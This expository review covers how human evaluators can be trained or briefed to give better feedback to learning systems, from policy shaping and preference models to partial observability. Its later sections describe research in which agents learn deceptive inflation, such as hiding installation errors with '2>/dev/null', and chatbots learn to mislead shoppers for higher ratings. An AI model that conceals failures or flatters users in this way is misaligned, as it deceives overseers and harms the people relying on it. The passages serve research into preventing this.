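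Wall and colleagues measured the classifiers by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the travel articles and flags few others. The median was 0.240 with the tips and 0.224 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .34). Three experts had a median of 0.294, so room for improvement was limited in the time available.

According to the paper's abstract, people with the tips felt the task took less effort and was less mentally demanding. Their median ratings were lower, at 4.5 against 5 for effort and 3.5 against 5 for mental demand on a seven-point scale, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = .58 and p = .09). With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Both groups had watched about 15 minutes of training videos on machine learning and the software and passed a quiz on them, so the comparison only shows what the tips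 added to that training.

### What silence means

None of this advice told people how the learner would interpret a signal. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues came closer to explaining the learning rule by telling people how a program would interpret their silence. Their 26 volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they gave no feedback on about 30% of the actions.

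#### How policy shaping uses a judgement

A program that treats feedback as reward, as Sophie's does, makes quite heavy demands on its teacher. Cederborg and colleagues point out that an action which creates a problem would have to cost more than all the praise for the good moves that later limit the damage. Under the rule they used, policy shaping, a judgement is simply evidence about whether an action was a good choice in that situation. Let $d$ be the number of "correct" presses for the action minus the number of "bad" ones, and let $C$ be the probability that any one press is right. The probability that the action is good is then

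$$\Pr\nolimits_c(a) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

Cederborg and colleagues set $C$ to 0.7. With no feedback, $d$ is 0 and the probability is 0.5. One "correct" press raises it to 0.7, two raise it to $0.49/(0.49+0.09) \approx 0.84$, and three raise it to about 0.93. One "bad" press lowers it to 0.3, and a "correct" and a "bad" press cancel out. The program multiplies this probability by the one it learned from playing the game, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of the available actions add up to one.

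The same feedback can lead a program to act differently depending on how it interprets silence. Suppose Pac-Man can go left or right and the program's own experience favours neither. A teacher has seen both moves, approved of going left and said nothing about going right. If the program ignores silence, going right keeps its value of 0.5 and the program goes left with probability $0.7/(0.7+0.5)$, or 58%. If it counts silence as "bad", going right drops to 0.3 and the program goes left 70% of the time. If it counts silence as "correct", it goes left 50% of the time.

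#### What happened when people were told

Each volunteer judged two videos with no instructions about silence. The researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it hadn't made a mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they looked new. The scores below are averages over 1,000 games of learning, on the two game boards shown in the videos:

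| Source of the feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher because it had only one winning strategy and marked other winning moves as bad. Surprisingly, telling people that silence would count as approval reduced the benefit of their feedback by about 40% on the first board and by more than two thirds on the second (fourth row).

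The drop in scores suggests that knowing the learning rule makes people worse teachers only if the program really did count their silence as approval. Cederborg and colleagues don't say how it treated silence for these scores, but they later present the effect of interpreting silence as a separate comparison, which implies that here the program ignored it. If so, the instructions could explain the drop. They told people to press "correct" only when they were sure Pac-Man had taken the best action, and to stay silent when it was doing reasonably well, so the program never received much of the approval of people who complied. The other group was told to press "correct" for anything reasonable, so the program still received their approval, and their scores hardly changed.

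On this interpretation, the fourth row shows the effect of a briefing that didn't match the learner. Developers could create the same mismatch by changing how a system handles missing feedback and forgetting to update the evaluators' instructions.

The order of the videos can't easily explain the drop, because both groups did the rounds in the same order and only one got worse. The size of the drop is less certain. Each group had only 13 people, and Cederborg and colleagues calculated their narrow margins of error as if 30 training runs from one person's feedback came from 30 different people.

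#### Reinterpreting silence instead

Cederborg and colleagues then trained the program on feedback from people who had been given no instructions about silence, interpreting the silence in different ways. The program learned best when silence counted as "good", which supports premise 1. Counting silence as "good" also worked better than counting it as "bad" on feedback from people who had been told it would mean "bad".

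People may naturally stay silent when things are going well, and may keep doing so even when instructed otherwise. But the videos also favoured reading silence as approval. The researchers had played the games themselves, and most of their moves must have been sensible, since marking every move as good produced better learning than marking every move as bad. In videos of a clumsy player, it might be better to read silence as disapproval.

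Either way, the developers could improve the program without telling the teachers anything. Cederborg and colleagues propose going further by having the program learn what each teacher means by silence, since some people may stay silent after an acceptable move and others after a slightly bad one.

### Learners that show what they have learned

A person can also teach well without knowing the learning rule if they can see its results. On its *Sophie's Kitchen* page, the MIT Media Lab recommends making the learner's state visible, for example by having it look at what it intends to use next. MacQuarrie reports that when Sophie, the learner, did this and took longer over uncertain choices, players gave more guidance when it was unsure and less when it wasn't.

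Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, asked 30 people with no background in robotics to teach a robot arm to move through a small maze. They guided the arm by hand from a starting zone to the goal, and the robot had to learn to reach the goal from 140 starting points. In one condition, people saw a picture after each demonstration, with a green path from every starting point the robot could now handle and a red path from every one it couldn't. In another, they also had rules to follow, such as starting the next demonstration close to a successful path, near the largest cluster of failures.

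Sena and Howard measured teaching efficiency, the share of starting points the robot had mastered divided by the number of demonstrations. A robot that masters 90% after seven demonstrations scores about 13%. Median efficiency was 7.6% with no help, 13.4% with the picture, and 14% with the picture and the rules. They describe the gain from the picture as "approximately 180%", but the increase from 7.6% to 13.4% is about 76%.

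Adding the rules to the maze picture made no significant difference, but the recipe for "angry face" made a large one. This may be because a recipe helps most when people can't see what is missing. The maze picture already showed them what was missing, whereas the face teachers could test their robot on only one face at a time.

#### Choosing what to show

Few real tasks can be shown in a single picture. In Sena and Howard's second experiment, a full-sized robot arm had to learn to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions, and each attempt took about 25 seconds. They recruited 36 people at a horticultural site and divided them into four groups. One group saw no attempts while teaching. Another watched the robot repeat the demonstration it had just received, a third chose which plants to test it on, and the last watched it attempt the four corners and the centre of the tray after every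 demonstration.

| What teachers saw while teaching | Mean efficiency | Positions the robots still couldn't handle, all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 499 |
| A repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 619 |
| Tests of their own choice | 15.3% | 485 |
| Five fixed tests | 23.5% | 827 |

Only the fixed tests improved efficiency significantly. A repeat helped people notice slips, such as demonstrating the wrong plant, but gave them no information about the other 99 positions. Access to information about a system isn't enough if people don't know which questions to ask it. The people who could choose their own tests could have found out what the robot had learned, but they still didn't teach much better than people who saw nothing.

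The teachers who watched the fixed tests were the best informed and used each demonstration efficiently, but the last column shows that their robots ended up with the most gaps. Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers ran out of time or stopped too early. Sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, and watching five attempts after each demonstration took up about two of them.

The robot could choose the questions instead. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes a robot that learned shapes such as a snowman from paper cut-outs. To request an example that would settle its uncertainty, it pointed at a piece, looked towards a possible replacement and lit up its ears in the right colour. A pilot study suggested that these requests could make teaching more accurate and efficient, but might also upset the balance between teacher and robot.

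#### When seeing more doesn't help

In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 online participants taught a simulated learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Whenever the teacher picked an object, the learner showed its prediction by moving towards a bin, and then received the correct answer.

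Whether the display helped depended on what was wrong with the learner. One version started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. Its teachers could see it getting the outer ring wrong, so they gave it more examples from there, and it learned better. A version without that bias learned equally well with or without the display.

The last version couldn't represent shape, so it couldn't learn the outer-ring rule from any amount of teaching. Its teachers saw the errors on the display and gave it more examples, but it ended up worse than when teachers saw no display. The extra examples presumably made it worse at the nearest-bin rule, the only one it could learn. The display did give these teachers a more accurate idea of what the learner could do, but the remedy was to stop teaching and fix the learner. Discovering such a limit is useful if evaluators can report it to the developers.

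Huang and colleagues then repeated the task with the biased learner and 17 students, using a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it predicted. They deliberately didn't say what the head movements meant. The nine students who worked it out taught the robot better than they had without the head movements. The other eight thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding to show it had understood, and they didn't improve. Everyone taught without the head movements first, so practice may account for some of the gain, though it evidently did little for the eight who misread the robot. Huang and colleagues suggest explaining the head movements beforehand.

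## Training people to follow the preference rule an algorithm assumes

A learning program can infer the wrong preferences from people's choices if its preference model, its assumption about how people choose, is inaccurate. Researchers can correct the model or teach people to choose the way it assumes.

### Three ways to judge part of a journey

The preference model matters most when people compare pieces of a longer task, which researchers call segments. Suppose a delivery van drives around a grid. Each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the trip. In both segments, the van starts five moves from the goal and makes three moves. In segment A it moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In segment B it moves towards the goal and collects none.

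*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Path A scores −3 + 2 = −1 and path B scores −3, so A is better.

Two other rules also count what the van can still earn. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a position $s$, meaning the most points the van can expect to collect from there onwards. If each coin disappears once the van has collected it, and there are no others, the van can do no better than drive straight to the goal. The starting position is therefore worth 50 − 5 = 45 points. *Change in expected return* is the partial return plus the value of the final position, minus the value of the starting position. *Regret* adds up how far each move fell short of the best move available at the time:

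$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the segment, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the van's expected return if it makes move $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and drives perfectly afterwards.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Value of the final position | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Change in expected return | −1 + 42 − 45 = −4 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 |
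| Regret | 4 | 0 |

When every action has a predictable result, as here, change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed. The two can differ when results depend on chance. Suppose the van can either stop with zero points or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 9 points and losing 10. The gamble loses half a point on average, so taking it has a regret of 0.5 whether the van wins or loses. But if the van wins, its change in expected return is +9.

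Algorithms usually assume that people follow their rule with some noise. The chance that someone prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to segment $\sigma_2$ is then a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[g(\sigma_1) - g(\sigma_2)\right]}}$$

The score $g$ is the partial return, the change in expected return, or the negated regret. Path A leads by 2 points under partial return, so the chance that someone prefers it is 0.88, but it trails by 4 under regret, where the chance is 0.02.

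Cross-entropy loss measures how well a rule predicts the choices people made, and developers usually minimise it when they fit a reward model. It is the average of $-\log P$ over those choices, where $P$ is the probability the rule gave to the option the person chose. Lower is better, and a rule that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69. When someone picks path B, that choice has a loss of 2.13 under partial return and 0.02 under regret.

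### How people choose without instruction

Algorithms usually assume the partial return rule, but the regret rule describes people better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret rule and tested both rules on 50 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was a larger version of the van example, in which coins stayed in place and hitting a sheep lost the player 50 points and ended the trip. The researchers first taught everyone the rewards, as sums of money, and let them drive the van. The researchers could then calculate what each rule predicted for each pair of segments.

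Over 1,812 choices, the loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. This means partial return gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%. Regret describes the choices better but still leaves a lot unexplained. People could hardly have followed the regret rule perfectly, because the task was deliberately too hard for them to find the best route from most positions.

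The regret rule also led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return when the set of choices was small, though both rules usually did so with large sets. Knox and colleagues had collected an extra batch of choices to improve partial return's results, and without that batch, partial return produced driving worse than random moves.

### What a program infers under the wrong rule

Suppose people choose by regret and pick path B, but the program assumes partial return. It must find rewards that give B's three moves a higher total than A's, so it may learn that moving towards the goal is rewarding in itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a program learns how far each move falls short of the best one. In the example, it would learn a reward of 0 for each move towards the goal, −2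 for a plain move away, and −1 for a move away that collects a coin.

A van that maximises those rewards still drives straight to the goal, although they aren't the true ones. It may even learn faster, because the reward for each move now indicates whether the move was good. This may be why partial return has worked well in practice despite being a poor description of how people choose.

Choices between segments of equal length don't reveal the overall level of the rewards. If the program adds two points to every move, the totals for both paths rise by six and the predicted choices stay the same. But a move towards the goal then earns 2 points and a plain move away earns 0, so the van can drive back and forth forever, earning 2 points per round trip, and has no reason to arrive. Treating the learned numbers as rewards changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those,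 whether performance got better or worse depended on whether the van could earn points by going round in a loop, as Knox and colleagues had predicted.

Choices that follow partial return perfectly don't solve this problem, because they contain no information about the level either. They may also not show whether a risk is worth taking. Someone who compares outcomes will always rank winning a gamble above stopping, and stopping above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11, even if the gamble is only worth taking at 11. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that unlimited choices made by regret identify the best behaviour, while choices made by partial return sometimes can't.

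In the opposite mismatch, people pick path A because it has the higher partial return, and a program that assumes regret wrongly infers that the detour was the better decision.

### Teaching people the rule

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose. They used the van task and again taught everyone the rewards. They counted how often people's choices matched the target rule. They also had the program learn rewards from each group's choices, on the assumption that people followed the target rule, and checked how often those rewards led to near-optimal driving.

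| What the researchers changed | Target rule | People (changed / control) | Choices matching the rule (control → changed) | Learned rewards, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the scores | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
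| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| New question, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

The last column is weaker evidence than the column before it, because the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves and ran no significance tests on them. When they tested the choices, they also treated each choice as a separate observation, although in most experiments each group's choices came from only nine or ten people.

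In every comparison of partial return with regret in the table, the control group's choices matched regret more often. Training people in partial return therefore mostly meant overriding how they already chose, while training them in regret could change their choices less.

#### Displaying the scores

In the first experiment, people saw each segment's partial return or regret beside the picture. Nobody told them to use it, but their choices moved much closer to the corresponding preference rule. The learned rewards also improved, though this may be partly due to differences in the segment pairs. The extra pairs that help a partial-return program made up 46% of the data in the partial-return group and 21% in the control group.

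Developers couldn't use this method in practice, because displaying the scores requires knowing the reward function that the program is supposed to learn. It mainly shows that people will use the scores if they have them.

#### Training

In the second experiment, people learned to calculate either partial return or a simplified version of regret, then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. They also learned what to avoid. The partial-return group, for example, was told not to pick a path just because the van looked likely to score more later. Everyone then judged 50 test pairs without feedback or scores on the screen.

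Both groups' choices moved towards the rule they had learned. The partial-return group moved further, but the program learned worse rewards from that group's choices than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to missing information about the level of the rewards. Only 72 of the 500 pairs had one segment that ended early. These pairs help because adding a constant to the reward for every move raises the longer segment's total more, so the choice gives some information about the level.

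To check this, the researchers added 50 artificial choices in which one van reached the goal early and the other was still driving. The program then learned good rewards more often from every group's data. The training had changed how people chose, and the failure came from which pairs they judged and from the rule itself. The program that assumed partial return did well with choices from people who had learned regret, so developers using it for this task would have done better to train people in the "wrong" rule. Measuring how well evaluators fit the assumed preference model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the trained system. The paper still concludes that all of the training led to better rewards, which contradicts its own results.

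The experiment also can't isolate the effect of training, because the researchers changed the question as well. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial-return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?" Some of the change may come from this wording alone. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from each of these two groups for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

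#### Taking the training to a new task

Evaluators usually can't train on the task they will judge, because the developers are still trying to find out its rewards. So in a follow-up, people trained with the van and then judged a task with different rewards, in which a spaceship flew through asteroid fields and collected gold nuggets. Training in partial return carried over well, but training in regret had no effect on people's choices there.

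Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret takes more mental work than adding up a score. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also rated themselves worse at calculating their score, at 4.6 against 6.0. But 2.4 is towards the easy end, so I suspect the simpler explanation, that the control group already matched regret 73% of the time, is at least as important. The researchers mention this too, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation.

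The program nevertheless learned better rewards from the regret group than from the control group. The two groups' choices fitted the rule equally well, so conformity to the rule can't explain the difference. The difference may be due to chance, or the training may have changed the choices in a way the measure doesn't detect.

#### Changing only the question

Changing the question evaluators are asked takes almost no effort and no training. To encourage preferences based on partial return, the researchers asked, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage preferences based on regret, they asked, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They chose both questions from shortlists by voting among themselves.

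The first question moved people significantly towards partial return, by about half as much as training had. The second made no significant difference. The program learned better rewards from both groups, again including one whose choices hadn't clearly changed. The researchers had to exclude 33 of the 60 participants, and those who remained may have been unusually careful.

In the last experiment, tunnels sent the van to a random place on the grid, so that regret and change in expected return gave different answers. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to encourage people to choose by change in expected return. It had no significant effect on that, but it significantly moved people towards choosing by regret. The question about decision-making was supposed to encourage choosing by regret, but it slightly reduced the share of choices that matched regret. Developers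 therefore can't rely on what a question seems to mean and would have to test it on people first.

### Whose preference is it afterwards?

One might object that developers ask people what they prefer in order to fit the system to them, while this training changes people's answers to suit the system. Someone who would naturally pick path B, but has learned to pick path A, no longer reports what they want the van to do.

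Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values. A person who picks A under the partial-return rule still wants the van to reach the goal. Their choice only indicates which option has earned more points so far, and a program that knows this can interpret it correctly. The researchers also suggest collecting choices under several rules, because each rule reveals something different. For example, choices based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while choices based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

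This reply is sound for the van, but the experiments couldn't have shown otherwise, because the researchers gave everyone the rewards and no participant's own values were at stake. Outside the laboratory, people may not have a fixed set of values that they express in different ways. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) asked 15 people to rate how harmful prompts were from 1 to 100. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved the average rating by 17.7 points. This is weak evidence, since the survey used only two pairs of prompts and only one pair showed a significant change, but it fits the idea that people partly form such judgements while answering.

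Participants also noticed when the rule they were taught differed from their own. After training with the van, the partial-return group rated their agreement with what they had learned at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret group. Asking evaluators to apply a rule they partly disagree with is hardest to defend when they are supposed to represent the public.

Reusing the data is a more practical danger. If a dataset records only that people "preferred" path A, another team may use it to train a program that assumes regret, and the program will learn to take detours for coins. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examine RLHF as a kind of survey and a kind of content moderation, and argue that both views call for much more transparency than developers now provide. At a minimum, developers should disclose the question evaluators answered and what they learned beforehand.

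### Do the rules matter for language models?

Teaching evaluators about regret currently doesn't help with most chatbot training, because the algorithm treats each reply as a single action with nothing after it. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that, in this case, the usual training method is the same whether it assumes the partial return rule or the regret rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues agree that the difference between the two rules mostly disappears for single replies.

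The rules can favour different replies once a conversation continues. Suppose a user makes a vague request, and one reply guesses what they meant while the other asks a question. The guess may look more useful, but the question may lead to a better answer two turns later. Which one an evaluator should prefer depends on whether they are judging the reply or where it leads. Little of the available data tests this. According to *MUSIC* (2025), widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single turns or of conversations that differ only in the last turn. *InterMT* (2025) collected human preferences over longer conversations with text and images and modelled them both turn by turn and as whole conversations, but it didn't train people to follow either version.

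Developers can also avoid the problem by showing evaluators finished runs. If two runs start in the same place and both reach an end, no reward remains to be earned, and in a predictable environment the three rules give the same answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete runs partly for this reason, but notes that this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit. That is a serious drawback for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. The OSWorld-Pro annotators labelled whether each step made progress, so they were answering something close to the regret question.

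#### Adapting the learner to people

Recent work on longer tasks has mostly changed the algorithm. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the alternatives were. Their method, RePO, therefore interprets preferences as regret. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a small Qwen model scored 65.5% with RePO and 56.7% with direct preference optimisation. But KTO, a method that makes a different assumption about people, scored 67.4%. The preference labels in these mathematics experiments came from checking whether the answers were correct, so the results show that the method can work, but not that people think in terms of regret.

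The regret rule is also demanding, because evaluators have to know roughly what perfect behaviour would have achieved. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a rule between partial return and regret that requires less knowledge of how the environment works. Such a rule would be useful when evaluators can see that a robot is doing badly but can't say what it should have done.

#### What evaluators expect the AI to do next

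Regret also assumes that the AI will act perfectly after the clip ends. Path B is better than path A only if the van will reliably finish the trip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) changes the formula to use the behavior the evaluator expects from the AI instead of perfect behavior. An evaluator who trusts a car may prefer a short road along a cliff, while one who doubts it prefers the long way round. If the car is worse than the evaluator thinks, the evaluator's preference for the short road can train it to drive off the cliff.

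A simulation tested this on a small grid with cliffs, using artificial evaluators and an agent that sometimes moved at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, evaluators who knew this produced an average score of −7.4, and those who assumed a perfect agent produced −8.5. When the agent was perfect, evaluators who believed so produced 7.9, and those who expected random moves half the time produced 3.5. Accurate beliefs weren't always best. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, evaluators who wrongly assumed it was perfect produced 3.1, and those who knew the truth produced 1.5.

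Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether they could change real people's expectations. Participants watched a simulated car either drive well or drift across lanes and crash, or watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Nobody trained a car on these choices, so it is unknown whether the shift would have improved its driving.

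Unlike a lesson in calculating regret, such a video is easy to follow and could work for any agent whose behaviour developers can show. Dandekar and colleagues recommend updating it as training proceeds, so that evaluators see what the current system can do. They also warn that the clips must be representative, because developers could hide failures and steer evaluators towards the answers the developers want.

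## Knowing the environment in which the AI acted

The crash video in Dandekar and colleagues' experiment changed what people expected of a car, but evaluators also need to know about the environment in which the AI acted. Someone who knows exactly how an AI was trained and how often it fails can still approve bad work because the error message never appeared on their screen. A lesson on reward models would not have helped the people judging the robot hand see whether it was touching the object.

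Such gaps are ordinary. A ChatGPT user can click thumbs up on an answer without seeing the web pages ChatGPT read to write it.

### Apparent and actual success

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. Let $\vec{s}$ be the full sequence of events, $\vec{o}$ the part the evaluator sees, and $G(\vec{s})$ the total reward the events deserve by the evaluator's own values. The evaluator's belief $B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability they give to each sequence $\vec{s}'$ that might have produced what they saw. They judge the events by the average

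$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}')$$

Evaluators who see only part of what happened judge an AI by its apparent return, which is the return they believe it achieved. The usual learning rule assumes they saw everything, so it treats their judgement as a judgement of what really happened. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest average apparent return, even if another behaviour has a higher actual return. The evaluators can have sound values and reasonable beliefs about what happened and still cause this error. If they all read the same log, they are likely to make the same mistake.

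#### A hidden installation error

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log of what the commands print. The agent gets 1 point for working drivers and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 for a failed attempt at CUDA. It can add `2>/dev/null` to its command, which discards any error messages. An evaluator who knew that a failure had been hidden would deduct a further point.

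After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the agent installed the drivers, which is also what it shows if the agent installed them and stopped. Stopping there is worth 1 point and the hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so an evaluator who thinks the two are equally likely values the log at −2. That is higher than the −4 an honest failure gets when the log shows its error message.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are as follows:

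| After installing the drivers, the agent | Actual return | Apparent return, evaluator 50% sure that silence hides a failure | Apparent return, evaluator 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The evaluator in the middle column trains the agent to hide its errors. Hiding them looks best to this evaluator until they are more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained a small simulated agent on an artificial evaluator's choices, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

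They also proved a result for cases where the events fully determine what the evaluator sees. If no behaviour both is best and looks best, training produces at least one of two faults, neither of which requires the agent to intend anything. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better partly because evaluators overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best behaviour. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up real value in a way that makes evaluators underestimate it less. They compare overjustification to a research student who spends a whole hour with a supervisor going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

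### Teaching evaluators what might have happened

A briefing changes what evaluators believe but not what they see, and sometimes the change in belief is enough. If evaluators learn that agents can suppress error messages and their suspicion rises from 50% to 90%, the last column of the table applies, and the agent does best by leaving its errors visible.

The same suspicion does harm when CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should then install the drivers and stop, which earns 1 point, but the suspicious evaluator still estimates its score at −4.4. A visible attempt at CUDA averages −2.5, and the evaluator estimates this correctly. So the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't concealing one.

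In the paper's second example, no fixed level of trust in a silent log leads the agent to learn the best action. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as stopping after Python. With a 50% chance of success, installing NumPy with this default log is worth 3 points on average, installing it with a long and annoying log is worth 2.5, and stopping is worth 1. But the quiet installation can never look best to evaluators, because it looks the same as stopping if it succeeds and worse if it fails. If evaluators are more than 30% confident that a silent log means success, the agent learns to stop. If they are less confident, it learns to produce the long log.

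Lang and colleagues point out that evaluators who knew exactly how the agent behaves and how the environment works, and who reasoned perfectly, would judge the agent correctly on average even if they saw nothing. So knowledge of the AI, such as how often this agent suppresses errors, can substitute for seeing the errors. However, developers would have to keep updating any briefing that taught evaluators this, as with Dandekar and colleagues' videos.

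Teaching is more promising when evaluators can see the evidence but don't understand it. If the log included the agent's commands, an evaluator who knew what `2>/dev/null` does could spot the trick immediately. The Linux course for the OSWorld-Pro annotators presumably helped fill such gaps in knowledge.

### Showing evaluators the outcome

Evaluators may also need to know about an event that hasn't happened yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution can rate the conversation immediately, but only finds out later whether the television has it. If the chatbot is trained on those early ratings, it is rewarded for making customers optimistic.

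The researchers trained small Llama models to advise customers on three products. The models could see each product's features, but the customers had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, giving 10,000 comparisons for training. In one condition, it compared them right after deciding what to buy. In the other, called partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

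Liang and colleagues scored each customer's outcome −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any product with that feature divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1. With immediate feedback, one chatbot's average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' outcomes averaged −0.71. With partial hindsight, satisfaction averaged only 0.41, but outcomes averaged 0.18.

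#### What people thought before and after

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person rated the service, and those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
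| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the chatbots about equally until they saw the outcome. For the first chatbot, early ratings had no significant correlation with how good the purchase was. Once people knew one fact about the television, they changed their ratings by more than a point, without needing an explanation of how the chatbot learned. This is good evidence that missing information about consequences can distort people's feedback in the same direction, and that supplying it helps.

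It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a model supplied all the feedback used for training. The researchers compared that model with people in only ten scenarios, though its preference matched the majority's in all of them.

#### What the method needs

Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and exposing people to bad ones can be unethical, so Liang and colleagues had a model simulate the outcomes instead. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't exploit them by flattering the customer as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Even when a small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, purchases averaged 0.12.

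The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. If it stops after $N$ steps, the estimated difference between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\bar{r}$ and $\underline{r}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible at one step. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 points at $N = 0$, about 1.1 at 20 steps and 0.05 at 50. A fault that surfaces months after an agent wrote the code would need a much longer simulation than a shopping trip does.

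Finally, the outcome has to include whatever the AI might misrepresent. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and hindsight would have shown that its racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper model had them too.

### When evaluators must find the outcome themselves

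People who check an agent's work often have to find out for themselves what it did, and recent studies suggest that giving them access to the environment is not enough.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent and could run code themselves in a separate panel. Some tasks had silent defects, where the program runs without error messages but does the wrong thing, such as applying faulty refund logic. In 23 of 71 attempts at these tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its solution. People didn't always deal with a defect even when they had evidence that revealed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), apparently describing the same study, adds that the 36 participants were confident while missing such defects.

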